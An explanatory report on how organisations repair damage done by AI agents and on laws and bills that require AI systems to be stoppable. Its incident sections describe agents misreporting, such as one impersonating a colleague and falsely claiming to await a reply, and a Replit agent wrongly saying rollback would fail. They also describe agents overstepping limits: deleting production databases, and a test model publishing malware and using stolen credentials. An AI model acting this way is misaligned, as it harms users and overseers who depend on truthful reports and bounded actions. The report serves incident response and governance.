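| Kind of effect | Example from the shop | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | A refund in the payment service's queue | Cancel it | An email that promised the money |
| Reversible | A price changed from $80 to $8 | Restore the old price | Orders placed at $8 |
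| Compensable | A refund that has reached a shopper's card | Charge the card again | A shopper who has already spent the money |
| Irreversible | An email that gave one shopper's address to another | Ask the recipient to delete it, and notify the person affected | A stranger who knows the address |

After the shop restores a price, its website looks as it did before the change. A compensating action is more visible, because the shopper's statement shows both the refund and the charge that offset it.

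The same effect can become harder to repair over time. A refund is pending while it sits in the queue and compensable once it settles, but if the shopper then closes the account, the money is probably gone. Repair also depends on the design of the receiving system. A deleted file is easy to restore if the storage service keeps deleted files for two days, but the deletion is irreversible if the service erases them at once and nobody has a copy.

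### What 1,000 wrong refunds cost

Suppose an American retailer's agent approves 1,000 wrong refunds of $40 each, or $40,000 in all, before someone suspends it. The retailer finds 600 of them still in the queue and cancels them. Another 300 have settled, and it recovers 70% of their value by charging cards again or asking shoppers to send the money back. The last 100 went to people who have closed their accounts or won't reply. The loss is

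(300 × $40 × 0.30) + (100 × $40) = $3,600 + $4,000 = $7,600

before staff time and messages to customers.

Most of the saving comes from stopping the queue quickly. If the retailer had let the queue run while it looked for the cause, and the 600 queued refunds had turned out like the other 400, it would have lost $19,000. Stopping the queue therefore saved $11,400, while all the later work on settled refunds recovered $8,400.

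That later work is still worth doing. If staff spend 12 minutes on each of the 400 refunds that went out, at $30 an hour, the work costs $2,400. But if the refunds had been $4 each, the same work would have recovered only $840, and the retailer should have written the money off.

The queue probably also contains some genuine refunds, say 60. Cancelling the whole queue would leave those shoppers without their money. The retailer can instead hold the queue, compare each refund with the warehouse's record of returned parcels, and release the genuine ones. Those shoppers might wait an extra day.

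### The order of the work

While the queue is on hold, the retailer should copy the logs, the queue, the agent's memory and the damaged records as they stand, because repairs can destroy evidence. Once someone has corrected a price, the database may no longer show that it was ever wrong, or for how long.

The retailer then needs a list of everything the agent did, and the agent's own reports are a poor basis for one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for some information. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It never changed the name back. Someone who read only those reports would have missed the name change, which was visible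 in the company's user directory.

The list should also start well before the first visible problem. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. In a ten-hour run, the error would occur just before the two-hour mark and the failure would become visible nearly seven hours later. These figures are only a rough guide for a shop, because an AI model annotated the runs and most of them were attempts to answer set questions.

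Other systems may have used the agent's bad data before the repair begins. The retailer's agent might have falsely marked 1,000 parcels as returned so that it could approve their refunds. The stock system would have added the goods to its count, and the website could have sold some of them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. With those links, the retailer could trace one false return to the refund, the stock entry and the new sale. Otherwise, it would have to match dates and product numbers by hand.

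Repairs usually need to go in reverse order. Suppose the website has sold a pair of boots that appears in the stock records only because of a false return. If the retailer deletes the return first, the stock count may fall to minus one, and another agent may order a pair to make up the difference. Cancelling the sale first, or finding the buyer another pair, avoids this. In the meantime, the retailer should take the doubtful stock off the website so that nobody else buys it.

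To verify the repair, the retailer needs records that the agent couldn't write to. The payment provider's statement should show 600 cancelled refunds and 400 paid ones, and a count of the items on the shelves should match the corrected stock figure. Staff should also check a sample of individual accounts, since two mistakes can cancel out in a total.

The agent should restart only after that, and restoring it to an earlier state may not make it safe. Wang and colleagues judged that a restore would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy, which the restored agent would have followed again.

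A restored agent can also repeat payments it has already made. Payment services often guard against duplicates by refusing a second request with the same label, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent generates each request afresh, so the label on a repeat may not match. The retailer's checkpoint could instead build the label from the order and item numbers, so that the payment service would recognise a second refund for the same boots however the agent worded the request.

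### Why restoring everything erases good work

A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. Restoring it is attractive in an emergency because nobody has to work out what the agent did.

Suppose the retailer takes a snapshot at midnight, the agent starts corrupting records at ten in the morning, and staff notice at noon. The shop takes 50 orders an hour. Restoring the snapshot removes the corrupt records, along with 600 genuine orders. The payment provider still has the shoppers' money and the courier may already have some of the parcels, so the shop's database no longer matches their records.

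If the database also keeps a continuous record of changes, the retailer can rebuild it as it stood at 9:59, which loses about 100 orders. Better still, it can build the 9:59 version as a separate copy and take from it only the records the agent damaged. The cloud host Railway offers this kind of recovery into a separate database. Its guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* also recommends rehearsing the restoration, because "a backup you have never restored is unverified".

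A more selective repair requires an action log that records each change with its inverse. For the price that the agent cut from $80 to $8, the inverse is to set it back to $80. Before doing that, the repair program should check that the price is still $8. If a manager has since set it to $75, restoring $80 would overwrite the manager's decision.

### Research on undoing an agent's steps

In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues proposed GoEX, a system for running actions that a language model generates. They suggested that people could check the result of an action afterwards instead of approving it beforehand. This is reasonable only if people can undo the action or have limited the damage it can do, and they designed GoEX around those two safeguards.

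Later systems borrow the saga, an older idea from database research. A saga divides a long task into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a step fails, the saga runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. It would cancel the hotel and then the flight. The traveller might still owe a cancellation fee, even if both cancellations succeed.

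*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to groups of agents. It stores the inputs, outputs and reasoning for every step, so the system can compensate for a step even if the agent that took it is no longer available, for example because a stop has switched it off. Perera and colleagues object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the plan, choose the compensating actions and find the information those actions need. The model can get any of these wrong.

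Their own system, RAC, leaves most of the undoing to conventional software. It logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary and then asks a model for an alternative. If neither works, RAC goes back through the log and calls the compensating tool for each completed step, using details such as a flight's confirmation number. Preferably, the tool's developer has specified which action cancels which. If nobody has, RAC asks a model to work it out.

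Perera and colleagues tested RAC on two sets of tasks with deliberate disruptions. On complex problems, it did at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery methods based on language models in both time and token use. They had to add unsolvable cases to one set because an agent could solve every original problem by trying again. The result is a good argument for keeping a language model out of routine repairs, but speed and token use don't measure how much damage remains after a repair.

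RAC would need some changes before it could help the retailer. It normally starts a rollback when a tool reports an error, but a wrong refund doesn't cause one. Users can add their own checks for mistakes such as a refund with no returned parcel, and the retailer would depend on those. RAC also rolls back everything in the log, including the genuine refunds that the retailer wants to keep. And if RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. RAC could therefore report a complete rollback while 1,000 shoppers still had emails promising them money.

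Repair is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others that have acted since, and describes rollback as the part of its design that current systems are furthest from supporting. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed, about 6%.

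### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, one of its coding agents, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, as the founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had hit a credential problem while working in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, so a person would have had almost no chance to press a stop button.

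Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the database, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy he could find was three months old. Restoring it got his customers working again, but without any bookings or new accounts from those three months. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest customers were still paying through the payment company Stripe but were missing from the PocketOS database, and he expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

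Railway later recovered the whole database. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not customers ask for them. He adds that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. By the time the data was back, PocketOS and its customers had spent at least a day working from the old copy, so someone would still have had to merge their new entries with the recovered data.

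Other customers may not get the same outcome. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had lost a volume to the same command and asked whether any copy survived. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

Railway already had a much better safeguard. When a person deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it. The API, which the agent used, had no such delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API.

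A holding period has to be longer than it takes someone to notice a mistake. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been more than enough. If the American retailer held every refund for a day and found the fault within that day, it could cancel all 1,000 and lose nothing. But genuine shoppers would also wait an extra day. The retailer could delay fewer of them by holding only refunds for parcels that the warehouse hasn't scanned.

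Some actions, such as sending out personal data, need approval beforehand because nothing done later can offset them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* has the deployer classify actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Crane argues that an agent must not be able to complete the confirmation by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, probably fails that test because an agent can type it too. A code sent to someone's phone would be safer, provided the agent can't read the messages.

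### Replit's rollback

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit, which also hosted his work. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him a rollback wouldn't work, and he then recovered the data manually. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had been wrong and "the rollback did work".

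In both cases, the first assessment of the damage was too pessimistic. Lemkin had only the agent's claim that the data was gone, while Crane had Railway's documentation and a dashboard that showed no backups. A company in this position should try every available way to restore the data, and ask its host about hidden copies, before rebuilding records by hand. It should restore into a separate copy so that a failed attempt doesn't make things worse.

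Rolling back on Replit was a broad repair. According to company terms quoted by The Stack, a rollback affects the entire development environment and removes later edits by the user as well as by the AI. This would suit someone who notices a deletion within minutes, but a team that had worked for three more days before noticing would have to choose between its old data and its new work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. The separation is probably more valuable, because it also protects users who forget to switch modes.

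### A malicious package on 15 outside systems

Damage is harder to repair when it is in other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to have no internet access but did. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

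By then, 15 systems had downloaded and run the package. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems, including a database.

Removing the package prevented further installations but didn't repair any of the 15 systems. Their owners would have to remove whatever the package had left behind, replace any credentials it could have read, and look for signs that someone had used the old ones. Replacing a credential makes the stolen copy useless, but anything the thief has already read stays exposed.

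Nobody could start this work until they knew about the problem. Anthropic began reviewing its tests on 23 July 2026, found this incident and two others the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached at first hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic later reported that it had notified everyone affected, and that in August it had found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. That incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so a 48-hour holding period would not have helped.

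After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 records of model runs to about 481 million and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. The first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, which is a good reason to check such a list by a second method before reporting it as complete.

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted some records. The company could restore the deleted records if it had a backup. It couldn't make the downloaded data private again, although Anthropic could delete its own copies and help the company identify whose data they contained.

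### Who repairs the damage and who pays

The owner of a damaged system usually has to repair it, because nobody else has the access or knows how the system should look. It would have been wrong for Anthropic to log in to 15 strangers' computers to remove its package, even with good intentions. But only Anthropic had a full record of what its model had done, which the owners needed. A company whose agent damages someone else's system should therefore hand over the times, the commands and the list of exposed credentials as soon as it can, without waiting to discuss money.

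One common approach in the economics of accident law is to make whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply pay for it, which gives that party a reason to prevent it next time. This is hard to apply to the PocketOS case because four companies contributed to the deletion. PocketOS left a powerful token in a file and had no recent backup outside Railway. Cursor's agent used the token despite instructions not to take destructive actions. Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway's system erased the volume immediately and without requiring confirmation.

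Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and Railway most of all. He says he created the token to manage web addresses and had no warning that it could also delete a live database. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but he concedes that the company hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Railway introduced the delay for every customer at once within a week, and its dashboard already had the same feature, which supports Crane's side. On the other hand, Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and an outside copy would have protected PocketOS against many other failures too. Railway and PocketOS probably each bear some of the responsibility. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

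The rental companies were in the weakest position. They hadn't chosen the agent and couldn't have kept it away from the token, but they spent their Saturday on emergency repairs.

Payment was simpler in Replit's case because one company supplied the agent and hosted the database. According to NDTV, Masad promised to refund Lemkin for the trouble and to investigate what had happened. A refund would have been less satisfactory if the rollback had failed, because the price of a coding tool could be far smaller than the cost of losing a business's database.

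Anthropic traces its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, and says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It also says it is working with the affected organisations on repairs. Its July report doesn't mention compensation.

The American retailer would have to decide who bears its $7,600 loss. If its own staff removed the check for a returned parcel, it has little reason to ask anyone else to pay. If the developer changed the model overnight and the same fault appeared in 50 shops, the developer would be the better one to pay, since it could have prevented all 50 failures with one test. In either case, the retailer should compensate the shopper who bought boots that didn't exist, and anyone who paid an overdraft fee after a surprise charge, before it argues with its suppliers.

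These arguments are easier to settle in a contract than during an incident. The retailer could ask its host how long deleted data stays recoverable and how quickly the host will say whether it can be recovered. It could also require its agent supplier to keep logs long enough to investigate a fault that surfaces months later, and agree which company will contact affected customers. Crane wants hosts to publish their recovery times. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether his data was recoverable.

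## What laws and bills require a stop to cover

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so a duty on every developer to be able to stop its systems, or to stop them when a government orders it, has to come from legislation. Very little such legislation exists so far. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of those apply to a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which predates the current AI boom. The other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. Several countries, including the UK, Canada and India, had no binding AI statute in July 2026.

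Perez's counting rules leave out some relevant stops. The survey doesn't count vehicle codes and other laws about older activities, so it excludes the kind of power California used to suspend Cruise's permits. It also excludes measures against a single user. For example, a Chinese technical document has providers cut off anyone who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. This is a very narrow stop, so the law probably contains more narrow stops than the count of seven suggests.

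### Stops already in law outside Europe

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, temporarily suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no institution is responsible for using it.

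China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and must keep the records.

California's AI Transparency Act contains one of the few narrow stops in American law. If a developer knows that a customer has modified its system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the developer must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours. Other customers can keep using the system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with much more dangerous incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but they require only a report and give no one the power to halt the model.

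### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and for general-purpose models. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the example here is a bank that uses one agent to assess loans and two others to answer questions and schedule appointments.

Under Article 14(4)(e), which covers the stop button, the provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can intervene or bring it to "a halt in a safe state". The provider is the company that supplies the system under its own name. How much the button stops depends on what counts as the system. If the bank bought the loan agent separately, the button stops only loan assessments. If a vendor sold all three agents as one system, a single button for all three would seem to be enough. The overseer must also be able to override individual decisions,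 but the provider largely decides which parts of the system, if any, can be stopped separately.

The phrase "safe state" is the closest this article comes to addressing the negative effects of a stop. It covers harm from a bad halt but doesn't obviously cover ordinary lost business. Perez adds that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on where someone halted it and what they preserved at each step, and no instrument in the survey addresses that.

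Article 26(5) requires the bank, as deployer, to suspend its use of the loan agent if it has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider and the authorities. This stops the agent at one bank, but others can keep using it with the same fault until they, the provider or an authority acts. Perez objects that the bank decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold, using instructions that the provider wrote. The bank has some reason to delay, since suspending the agent costs it money immediately.

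No public authority can press the Article 14 stop button. National authorities can require a provider to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but the provider may have up to fifteen working days to comply, whereas Knight Capital's router did its damage in 45 minutes. The duties can also fall on the wrong company. If the bank puts its own name on the vendor's loan agent, the bank becomes the provider and must supply a stop, though the vendor may be the only one able to build it.

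For general-purpose models, Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A restriction could be fairly narrow, but a withdrawal would affect every business that uses the model. The Commission may act where necessary and appropriate, which gives it grounds to try a restriction first but doesn't require it to.

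The rules for the two levels of stop take effect at different times. The Commission's power over models has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed the high-risk duties in Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the loan agent, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The EU can therefore already order the withdrawal of a whole model, but the Act won't require the bank's vendor to supply a stop button until December 2027.

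### From a full shutdown to four measures

American proposals have become more precise since California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in July 2026. It includes narrower measures and would also let the government order them.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the developer must be able to carry out | A full shutdown of training, the model and every derivative the developer controls | Stop the model producing output; end users' access; suspend an account, user or pattern of use; shut the system down |
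| Who decides | The developer, under conditions it sets out in advance | The developer, or the secretary of homeland security after an incident |
| Cost of the stop | The developer takes into account possible disruption to critical infrastructure | The secretary considers such disruption when writing the rules |
| What must be preserved | Nothing specified | The model's weights and telemetry |

SB 1047's caveat would have helped a power station that relied on a model, but not a shop. The newer bill's third measure would help the shop more, because it would require developers to be able to suspend one customer or one kind of use without interrupting service for everyone else.

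The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* that Lieu published (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to companies that offer an AI system to others, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and the computing power used to develop it was worth more than $100 million. The retailer would have no duties under the bill, but its agents would stop if the government ordered the model's developer to switch the model off.

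Before issuing an order, the secretary has to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that one of these incidents has occurred:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
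- A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Reaching the second threshold of $100 million would take 2.5 million wrong refunds at $40 each. The fourth has no minimum damage, so an agent that approved bad refunds just to close cases might meet it.

None of these incidents counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and it covers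 only companies that offer the technology to others. The sponsors would do better to state in the bill whether such an incident counts.

After an order, the developer must save the model's weights and its telemetry, the data the system records about its own operation. It must also notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order, which the government then verifies. This would help investigators, but it wouldn't preserve the retailer's payment queue or its agents' memory. The retailer would have to copy those itself, and the bill doesn't guarantee any warning before the model is switched off. None of the four measures would hold refunds already in the queue.

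### Whether the narrowest measure comes first

The secretary may order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That would probably prevent the secretary from shutting down a model used by millions of people because one agent made a small mistake. But it doesn't require the secretary to choose the narrowest measure that would work. Suppose an attack has done $200 million of damage, and the developer could end it either by suspending one pattern of use or by shutting down the model. Both might be proportionate, and the secretary could order the shutdown without explaining why the suspension wouldn't be enough.

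The bill describes a graduated scheme that includes slowing the model down, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary must consider this scheme and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what developers must be able to do. The clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat either requirement. Officials therefore have to consider the disruption a stop could cause when they write the rules, but they might not consider it when a model is about to be switched off.

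A small amendment could fix much of this by requiring the secretary to name the narrower measures she rejected and explain why. If this would delay the order, she could do it a day after issuing the order.

The penalties also favour broad stops for some companies. Violating the emergency provisions could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year from a system, and the secretary orders it to suspend one pattern of use immediately. If the developer needs two days to build a reliable filter, shutting down the whole system for that time costs it about $2.7 million in revenue and avoids a possible $40 million penalty. A day's revenue exceeds the maximum daily penalty only if the system earns more than about $7.3 billion a year. The real penalty could be much lower, because the secretary must hold a hearing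 and take good-faith efforts into account, but a nervous developer might not rely on that.

### Three other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. Kennedy seems to have a broad stop in mind, since he described the switch as "basically an emergency shut-off" (*Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, The New York Sun). On 16 September, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul did. This didn't defeat the bill, but the Senate had no timetable for a vote as of the day before, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

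The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to what the retailer needs. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, says the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write guidance on how an organisation can list its agents, verify who built them, monitor them and revoke any agent's access at any time. The guidance would therefore cover both stopping a single agent and the separate identities needed to do so. It would be voluntary for a shop, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Infoblox, for example, sells services based on the internet's domain name system and welcomes standards built on it.

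Gottheimer's office announced the bill's introduction on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. In mid-November, the law firm Crowell & Moring called it a proposal in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, internal use or release of a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't give to homeland security. This power could cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, and the government wouldn't have to wait for damage. But orders based on predictions will sometimes halt a model that would have done no harm, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards which orders those were.

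### The businesses that depend on the model

The sponsors argue that people should keep the ability to shut down a system that has become dangerous. Kennedy worries about models that improve themselves until nobody can control them. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, stresses that the bill covers only the most powerful systems and allows the government to order a slowdown as well as a shutdown.

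Paul wants Congress to understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Kennedy concedes that his bill is imperfect.

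Under the thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act, a small maker of medical software wouldn't need its own switch, which answers Paul's question. But if its prescription software runs on a model that the government orders off, the software stops too. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about business continuity, and Barlet of Illumio warned of the same kind of overnight failure.

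The bill's graduated measures and its provision for backups would help if they were mandatory, but the secretary only has to consider them. An earlier version of the model, used as a backup, may also share the fault that led to the order. A stronger argument for the bill is that businesses already face this risk without it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on export law and took two models away from everyone. The bill would at least require the developer to have a narrower stop ready. But it wouldn't prevent another government department from using a different law, and the bypass behind the June order probably wouldn't have counted as an incident under the bill.

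Lieu also argues that without a federal rule, there may be fifty state rules. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would reduce the variation between states but not remove it. A developer could still have to carry out a broader stop in some states than in others for the same fault, and might find it easiest to apply the broadest one everywhere.

By 26 November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to introduce it again. His position will be stronger then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democratic seats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is too few to override a presidential veto, which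 takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. President Trump dismissed calls for AI regulation in September, so a bill of this kind would need either his agreement or many Republican votes.

### Restarting, and paying for a mistake

The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause on when an emergency order ends, what the developer must show before it restarts the system, or whether service can return in stages. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

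If the order were a mistake, the developer filed its petition at the last moment and the secretary took the full five days, the model would be off for a week. The American company that loses $20,000 an hour with all its agents off would lose about $3.4 million, unless it could move them to another model. It couldn't use the bill's appeal procedure, because only the developer under the order can petition.

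The PAUSE Act, a failed Californian bill, dealt with restarting more directly, though for a much smaller stop. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator reviewed the case and decided what to do. The stop would have had an end point and someone responsible for reaching it. But the moderator would have been the operator's own employee or agent, so the company would still have been judging its own product. An emergency order could work similarly if it expired after a few days unless the secretary renewed it, with someone outside the department reviewing each renewal.

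The bill penalises developers that stop too little but provides no compensation for anyone harmed by a mistaken or overly broad stop. A deployer would have to rely on other law, and claims for damages against the US government over discretionary safety decisions rarely succeed. The deployer might have a better case against the developer if the order covered one pattern of use and the developer shut down the whole model. The bill neither creates nor bars a claim for losses from the wider shutdown, so the outcome would probably depend on their contract.
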